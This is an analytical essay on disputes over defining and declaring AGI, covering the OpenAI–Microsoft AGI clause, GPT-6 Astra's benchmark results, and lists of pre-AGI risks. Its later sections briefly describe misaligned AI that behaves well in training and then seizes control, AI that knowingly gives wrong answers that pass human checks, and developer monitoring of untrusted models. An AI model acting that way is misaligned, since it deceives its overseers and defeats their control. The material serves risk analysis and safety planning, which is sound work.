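Even when researchers grade a system carefully, someone still has to decide whether it counts as AGI. For most companies, that decision affects little besides publicity. At OpenAI it once had legal force, because the terms of its contract with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company, would change once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, but the two companies had already removed that provision.

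### OpenAI's definitions from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter treats AGI as a milestone that OpenAI or a competitor might reach first. It defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its firmest commitment is to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI. OpenAI said it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. To keep this commitment, someone must forecast a rival's success up to two years ahead, which is harder than recognising AGI once it exists.

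OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition no longer mentions autonomy or paid work, so a system that only gave advice could qualify. The charter's promise concerns a rival's project, but in 2023 OpenAI wrote mostly about its own training and releases. It thought companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and it said the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase computing power. These are mostly opinions about good practice, and few bind OpenAI to anything.

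In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* did not define AGI. The company said it used to expect a sudden moment when AI went from toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. If AGI arrives gradually, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

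The 2023 text had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and in 2025 OpenAI mainly changed what it concluded from that idea. On this view, somebody has to decide whether each new system is safe enough to release, without needing to decide when AGI has arrived. This approach is reasonable for a technology that improves in small steps, and it suits a company that sells access to its models, but it works only while mistakes are small enough to recover from. OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

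Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026. He repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but he didn't define AGI and left out the charter's promise to stop competing. The closest replacement is a statement that OpenAI expects it will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the charter emphasised long-term risk and responsible development, while the new text has more about prosperity and social change. Altman also called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced. OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be open about when, how and why its principles change, but it doesn't explain what happened to the promise to stop competing.

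### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreements

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of this arrangement. The arrangement was meant to let OpenAI raise money without selling rights to the technology it considered most important. But a contract that depends on whether AGI has been reached needs a more concrete test than the charter's, and someone to apply it.

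| Date | Who would decide | What a finding of AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not stated in the announcement | Microsoft's licence covers only earlier technology |
| 2023 | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

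According to OpenAI's website in 2023, the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat asked what it would mean for six people to decide this for OpenAI and, in effect, for the world. The board also had an interest in the answer, since Microsoft's licence would not cover any system the board called AGI.

The companies also had a financial test. According to documents described by The Information, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder reports that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked distant.

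Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with no competition, and a system that matched people at everything might earn little if rivals sold the same thing cheaply. The wording also refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system qualified before it had earned the money. Judging that claim would again have required a forecast.

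By 2025 the clause was causing serious trouble. Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it would declare this too early. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises press reports from that summer that OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

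Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure as a for-profit company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline. In the agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave up its position as sole judge and accepted that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so a finding of AGI would no longer end its access to the technology.

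Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its access to confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had reasons to dispute the declaration. An outside judge was an improvement for the same reason that GAO wants independent assessors in engineering programmes. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the companies did not announce who would sit on it or what test it would use.

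The panel never received a case. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the payments are 20% of revenue and interprets the phrase about progress as a reference to the AGI clause. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies.

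The companies dropped a threshold that nobody could define and used dates and a sum of money instead. This is clearly better for a commercial contract, since both sides can plan around 2030. But it also removed the only arrangement that would have required outsiders to examine a claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman ended the briefing with the words quoted in the headline.

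Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Brockman's "I think we're there" had no contractual consequences in September 2026, but a year earlier lawyers might have argued about whether it counted as a declaration that affected OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft.

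Three days later Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies like OpenAI use to train their models. He did not define AGI, and Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence either. Marcus called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Altman had been more dismissive of the term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him from a recent podcast calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These remarks are hard to reconcile with the mission statement he had published in April, which is mostly about AGI. They fit better with the company's 2025 view of AGI as a point on a continuum, which would give it no reason to announce that AGI had arrived.

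No authority had to approve the release of GPT-6 Astra or Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American government's review of new models was voluntary and expressly not a form of clearance, and that the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. OpenAI did delay the launch for more testing, and kept the strongest hacking abilities from most customers, because it had found that the model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Unlike that level, Brockman's "AGI era" has no written description and no consequences attached to it.

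### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, tried to supply what Brockman and Huang had left out. On 10 September it compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Some are famous thought experiments, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and the Robot Student Test, in which it must attend university and earn a degree. Others are modern benchmarks. The table lists several of these tests with the evidence from AGI Society's comparison and from results described earlier.

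| Proposed test | What it requires | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Alan Turing) | Conversation like a person's | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | An original work that the system's designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% on the standard setup, 99.9% on the adapted one |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Eight of ten demanding tasks | None done, as far as Marcus knew on 3 September |
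| Employment Test | Doing people's jobs as well as they do | Only partial evidence, from benchmarks |
| Coffee Test and Robot Student Test | Acting in the physical world | None; OpenAI released Astra as software |

Astra came close to the maximum score on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3 and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6%. OpenAI reported scores well below the maximum on other tests: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Brockman had told reporters that Astra's skill at operating a computer was especially important. These results show large progress in that skill, but also many failures.

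Counting these as passes and fails would be wrong, because hardly any of the benchmarks has a score that means AGI. The exceptions are tests like the Marcus–Brundage bet, whose designers set a threshold in advance. AGI Society also observes that nobody had tested Astra directly on several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, according to EconoTimes (October 2026). This is the most awkward gap because OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as outperforming people at *most* economically valuable work. A good score would not have settled whether Astra meets that definition, but it would have been more relevant than results on a set of games.

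AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of several systems. Astra only formalised and checked OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of what Astra can do. The same caution applies to the first two rows of the table, where the results come from Astra's predecessors. A newer model usually keeps the abilities of an older one, so it is fair to infer that Astra has these abilities too, but the results don't show this directly.

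The same model can also perform very differently depending on how it is run. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Anyone who claims that Astra is AGI therefore has to specify its settings and the software around it.

Other measurements give little reason to single out GPT-6 Astra as the model that reached AGI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its gains were clearer on coding, where it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using about a third as much text. But Epoch AI ranked Astra first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on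 software engineering* gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at launch, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's later figure for Astra was 169.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about three and a half months of progress. If Astra was AGI, then Claude Fable 5.1 probably was too, or very nearly, though nobody had announced it as AGI.

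### Researchers who say AGI is here, and those who don't

Some researchers thought that AGI had arrived well before Astra. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that critics ask for things that general intelligence doesn't require, such as perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like a human one. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, yet we regard people as generally intelligent. Chen and his colleagues also argued that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and that the models of the time qualified by the same method.

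The argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI for making mistakes, but it deals less well with the uneven abilities of today's models. People are uneven too, but a person who can prove research-level theorems can also remember last week's conversation, while a model that can prove them may need outside help to do so. Whether this gap matters depends on how much breadth "general" requires, and the four contributors to *Nature* require less than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

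Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks people have confused generality with high ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely write. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a good deal about the world, and after that there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of it. He accepts that people work differently, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess.

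Agüera y Arcas had argued this in 2023 with Peter Norvig, and Morris and colleagues put that position at the lowest level of their grid, Emerging AGI. He uses the word consistently and has a point that generality and level are separate. But an employer or a government can learn almost nothing about what a system can do from knowing that it is AGI in this sense. Astra's release also doesn't change whether that kind of AGI has been reached.

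Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that Astra has matched every human cognitive ability. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, given how often leading models still miscount objects in pictures. But his standard is *all* human abilities, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions both say "most", so failing at something trivial would rule out AGI only under his definition.

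Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's standard could shift without any change in AI. "Generally smarter than humans" leaves unspecified which humans, at what tasks and with which tools. Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if she is right about the definitions, nobody can establish that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument is a better reason to withhold judgement than to say no.

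Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach belong to the small community that took up the term "AGI" when talk of thinking machines was out of fashion. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. That would count against calling Astra superintelligent, but AGI doesn't have to do anything that people can't.

Bach objects to the way models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still reason better. Current models are expensive compared with people. ARC Prize's run of Astra that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even when spread over all 135 games in the benchmark. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most definitions of AGI ignore efficiency, though ARC Prize's includes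 it.

Marcus's critics accuse him of changing his standard. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester, notes that he helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, some of which sound more like superintelligence. Forrester is right about those tasks, but using the ten-domain definition wouldn't necessarily change Marcus's answer, since it requires a score of 100% and a model that can't store new memories scores at most 90%.

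### Why the dispute grows as AI gets closer

No one has ever had the authority to decide what counts as AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) recounts that Shane Legg suggested the term for the title of a book in the early 2000s. A few years later, the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it in 1997. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and by 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Chollet all had different ideas of what the term meant.

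For a long time, disagreement over what AGI means did little harm. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the situation to a drive from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for most of the trip, because the roads to San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose are the same for thousands of miles. Near the end, the passengers have to name a city, and they may discover that they never meant the same one. In 2018, a researcher who meant AI that can do most paid work and one who meant AI that learns as efficiently as a person could agree that AGI was far away, but in 2026 whether it has arrived depends on which definition is used.

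Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the same dispute. It takes the continuing disagreement as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because people would have stopped arguing if AI had crossed the threshold. The article adds that even three OpenAI executives gave three different accounts of how close the company was.

A simple model shows how far each of them is right. Suppose that everyone has a fixed definition of AGI, and that current systems meet a share f of these definitions. The chance that two people picked at random disagree about whether AGI is here is then:

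chance of disagreement = 2 × f × (1 − f)

The chance of disagreement is 18% if AI meets 10% of the definitions, 50% if it meets half, and 18% again if it meets 90%. Disagreement therefore grows until AI meets half the definitions, as Irving's comparison suggests, and disappears only when AI meets all of them, as Huxiu expects. A lively dispute is good evidence that AI meets some definitions but not others. It can't show that AGI hasn't arrived unless the strictest definition is correct, and AI might meet the charter's definition years before it meets that one.

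Real disputes may last longer than the model predicts, because people change their definitions. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, and how the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Both practices prolong the argument, regardless of what the systems can do.

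## Lists of problems to solve before AGI

Researchers have written lists of problems that developers and governments should work on before AGI arrives, because deciding whether a system counts as AGI doesn't tell us whether the world can handle it. The broadest list is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). They use "AGI" for the Expert level of the grid by Morris and colleagues, which is the 90th percentile of skilled adults. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI takes over research, including research on AI, so that the world's total research capacity grows extremely fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could lose control of AI during such a period and would also face many other problems, some of which need work now.

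### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. In this scenario, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. History would turn out the same if everything sped up equally, but people would still think, argue and hold elections at the old speed. It would be as if technology had kept its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

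Their argument that this could happen starts from growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiply "effective" training compute by more than ten a year. Running a model of fixed ability also needs about a tenth as much computing power each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the rate for human researchers.

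MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before they meet constraints such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. They sketch two scenarios for the ten years after *parity*, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

| Growth per year | Recent trend | After parity, cautious | After parity, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
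| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | – | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁴-fold |

The fast scenario requires the kind of feedback loop that Cotra described, in which AI improves the software behind AI. Such loops often die out. The first successful office photocopier helped Xerox's staff work faster, and so presumably helped them design the next one, but the effect faded almost immediately. A loop sustains itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

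To convert research effort into technological progress, they use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4 because later discoveries are harder than earlier ones. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of growth at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

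For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up with the rising difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the cautious scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, which by the formula amounts to more than 300 years of progress.

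The obvious weakness in this argument is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. A drug trial takes months however many AI systems analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, replace some with simulations, and make rapid progress in fields like mathematics that need few experiments. If physical inputs get 30% of the weight in the formula, the required increase in research effort rises from 620-fold to roughly 7,000-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold. In one passage they compare this with a ten-billion-fold increase in the cautious scenario, but their table gives ten million, which is still a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase they allow for.

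A more serious problem is that, in the formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote, they consider a version in which AI researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that version, the ten-million-fold increase raises growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear. A century of progress in a decade is therefore a serious possibility, but their judgment that it is "more likely than not" depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments.

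It also depends on AI reaching parity. In early 2025 they thought AI might be able to automate many month-long research tasks in three to six years. If METR's latest trend continues, AI would reach month-long tasks by the summer of 2027, slightly earlier than that range, but the trend covers only software tasks at 50% reliability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an *industrial explosion* once robots can build factories and more robots. They calculate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could do the work of five people on $50,000 salaries and pay for itself within six months. This prediction is more speculative, since they say today's general-purpose robots are very clumsy. But faster research alone would cause most of the problems on their list.

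### The ten grand challenges

They call these problems *grand challenges*. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate painless extinction and the best future that people could achieve. This definition is broader than that of an existential risk and would include, for example, a technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Nobody can measure such a small fraction of the future's value, so in practice the threshold is a rough way of excluding minor problems.

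AI takeover comes first on the list. AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests might behave well in training, wait until people could no longer stop them, and then take control. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this only briefly because other researchers have covered it at length.

They give more space to destructive technologies. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and kill a larger share of the people they infect. One large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly, beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth. Defensive technology can be dangerous too, because a country that expects its rival to complete an effective missile shield may be tempted to strike first.

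Concentration of power is another danger. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, but an automated army built to obey one person would remove that check. The same technology could cause *value lock-in*, in which one set of views becomes permanent. Human supporters change their minds and die, but a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of a model it knew to be loyal. Countries might also lock themselves in by agreeing to have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both sides later regretted it.

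AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and nobody knows what would make a non-biological system conscious. Companies will have commercial reasons to make some AI systems seem as human as possible, and to train AI systems to deny that they have interests. Political rights would be particularly awkward, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, most of the power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.

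Space governance matters because industry in space could eventually outgrow industry on Earth. A country or company that got there first could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without attacking anybody. Competitive pressure makes this and other problems worse, because it favours whoever is most willing to cut corners on safety. It can also lead people to hand over more decisions to AI, each time for good reasons, until they have little influence left.

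*Epistemic disruption* means changes in how people form beliefs. AI could persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so suspicious of arguments that they ignore good advice. It could also help. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the overall effect to be positive.

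The last two items are abundance and unknown unknowns. Abundance is an opportunity that people could waste, for example if the gains went to very few of them. Unknown unknowns are on the list because nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the century's problems.

The number ten means little because the items overlap and differ in kind. A loyal robot army appears under both concentration of power and value lock-in, and competitive pressure is both a problem and a cause of other problems. The list is more useful as a reminder of problems that a narrower plan might leave out.

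### What can wait for superintelligence

A natural objection to preparing for all of this now is that an *aligned* superintelligence, one that does what people intend, would be much better than we are at solving these problems, so we could leave them until it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. If AI will soon be able to discover drugs far faster than people can, searching for them ourselves today achieves little.

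They propose a test for deciding which problems can wait. A problem needs early work if it will arise before superintelligence can help with it, or if a good opportunity to solve it will have closed by then. An opportunity can close because an early decision sets a precedent. The last major international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and they expected important new ones by around 2027, though they based this mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. An opportunity can also close because of time lags, since treaties take years to negotiate and people take years to train, even with very capable advisers.

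Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of winning and controlling everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to that gamble, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. If the value of resources grows with their square root, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise binding is very hard.

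Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could produce medicines and terrible weapons, but they expect it to come late, when superintelligence could help control it. They see limited value in preparing now, beyond having a few people develop expertise in case it affects other problems.

Work to prevent a small group from seizing power with AI cannot wait. An attempt is likely to come early, because an AI that helps people who already have money, high office or soldiers needs less ability than one that must take over alone. If the attempt succeeded, the same people would control later, more powerful AI, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. Political terms and chief executives' tenures last for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have got their jobs long before. Almost everyone in the United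 States would probably agree today that no small group should control the government, but that agreement will be harder to get once some people can see that they might be in the group.

The test is good, but its results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which people are bad at predicting. If AI made molecular manufacturing possible before anyone had an AI they could trust, the first verdict would be wrong. Early work can also change the order. Officials who handle sensitive material often can't use the best AI models, and changing the procurement rules now would let them get help sooner.

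### Lists written for AI developers

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) present Google DeepMind's plan for preventing "severe harm", meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They plan for AI one level higher on the grid by Morris and colleagues than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They sort risks into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs.

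| Risk area | What happens | Example | How they handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes | Attacking critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | Giving answers it knows are wrong but that pass human checks | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | Overloading a power line that needed maintenance | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
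| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Competition that lowers everyone's safety standards | Left to governance |

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because testing and staged releases already work well when nobody is trying to cause harm. They leave out structural risks because each would need its own solution, often a new institution, which a developer can't create alone. They say governance is at least as important as the technical work.

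"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats it as plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it favours "anytime" mitigations, which a developer could quickly add to its current way of building models. Against misuse, the developer tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, restricts and monitors access to it, and then tries to break its own defences. Against misalignment, the developer uses AI to help people supervise AI. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge notices more errors. The developer also treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, with limited permissions and constant monitoring, in case the training has failed.

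This preference means that slower research, such as work on formal proofs of safety, gets less attention even though it might give stronger guarantees. The approach assumes that AI abilities won't jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort, because a developer needs some warning to put even a quick remedy in place.

The four areas also leave out the possibility that the leaders of an AI company use their own model to seize power. This would not be misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because the developer would have intended the harm. It would not be a structural risk either, because changing one person's behaviour might have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their areas aren't exhaustive, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem one of the most urgent.

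In 2024 the head of a safety research group at Anthropic published a personal checklist for a leading developer. It has three phases based on what the best models can do, so the deadlines come sooner if progress speeds up. The first phase lasts until AI can replace people in every job they can do remotely. The second lasts until AI is broadly superhuman, and the third comes after that.

The first phase has 19 goals, including better security for models, tests for dangerous abilities, preparations for a pause, and early work on the welfare of AI systems. Staying close to the technical frontier, within strict safety rules, is perhaps the top priority because the safety work depends on access to the best models. The second phase has six goals. One is to solve the core problems of aligning superhuman AI, or a problem nearly as hard whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control.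 The third phase has no goals, because by then the important decisions should lie with legitimate public institutions.

Critics focused on the transition to superhuman AI. One thought that a model that could make AI research five times as productive would already need protection against the most capable state hackers, which the checklist left until the second phase. The same critic wanted a delay of perhaps five years between AI that matches top experts and AI that far exceeds them. Another complained that the checklist includes solving alignment without explaining how. That is true, though a list of goals can still help a company notice one it has neglected.

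### Which problems recur

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of five hard problems that AGI poses for national security (Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, towards the countries that are best at adopting it. It might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons. It might act as an independent agent outside human control. Finally, the race to build it might cause instability even if AGI never arrives, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do. Mitre wanted the government to understand the technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

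Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published another list of five problems in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. His answers are AI acting against people, terrorists using it to cause destruction, rulers or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

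The table shows which problems each list treats as a separate item or clearly includes in one.

| Problem | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Google DeepMind | Anthropic checklist | RAND | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous weapons in more hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small group seizing power | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Racing between rivals | Yes | Named, then set aside | – | Yes | – |
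| The welfare of AI systems | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Unforeseen effects | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Accidents without bad intent | – | Named, then set aside | – | – | – |
| Mass unemployment | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Ownership of resources in space | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Only loss of control and the spread of dangerous weapons appear on every list. That is some evidence that they're important, but the lists aren't independent. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses, and two of the five lists come from people at Anthropic. Each list also reflects what its readers can do. An AI company has little influence over space law, and a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity has little reason to discuss AI welfare. A problem that appears on only one list may be outside most of the writers' jobs.

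Amodei also emphasises that solving one problem can make another worse. Building AI slowly and carefully may let autocracies catch up with democracies, and the surveillance that could stop a terrorist could also help a government oppress its citizens. Someone who works through a list one item at a time can easily miss these conflicts.

### Whether alignment comes before everything else

Many people who expect superintelligence think such lists should have only one item, alignment. They argue that no other preparation will matter if misaligned AI takes over, and that aligned AI can solve the remaining problems. On this view, work on space law or digital rights takes time away from the only problem that decides the outcome.

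MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the second half of this argument with their test, since some problems arise too early or have solutions that expire. The word "aligned" is also ambiguous. An AI that follows its owner's instructions perfectly is aligned in one common sense, but it would also give a dictator a loyal army, so solving alignment in this sense would make one of the other problems worse. An AI that refused to help anyone seize power would be safer, but somebody has to decide in advance which orders it should refuse and whose interpretation of the law it should follow.

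The first half of the argument is right about the stakes, but where people should put more effort also depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 30% chance that a small group uses AI to seize permanent control. The chance of avoiding both is 80% × 70%, or 56%. Halving the risk of takeover would raise it to 63%, while halving the risk of a human power grab would raise it to 68%. If the chance of takeover were 50%, the chance of avoiding both would start at 35%, and halving the risk of takeover would help more, raising it to 52.5% rather than 42.5%.

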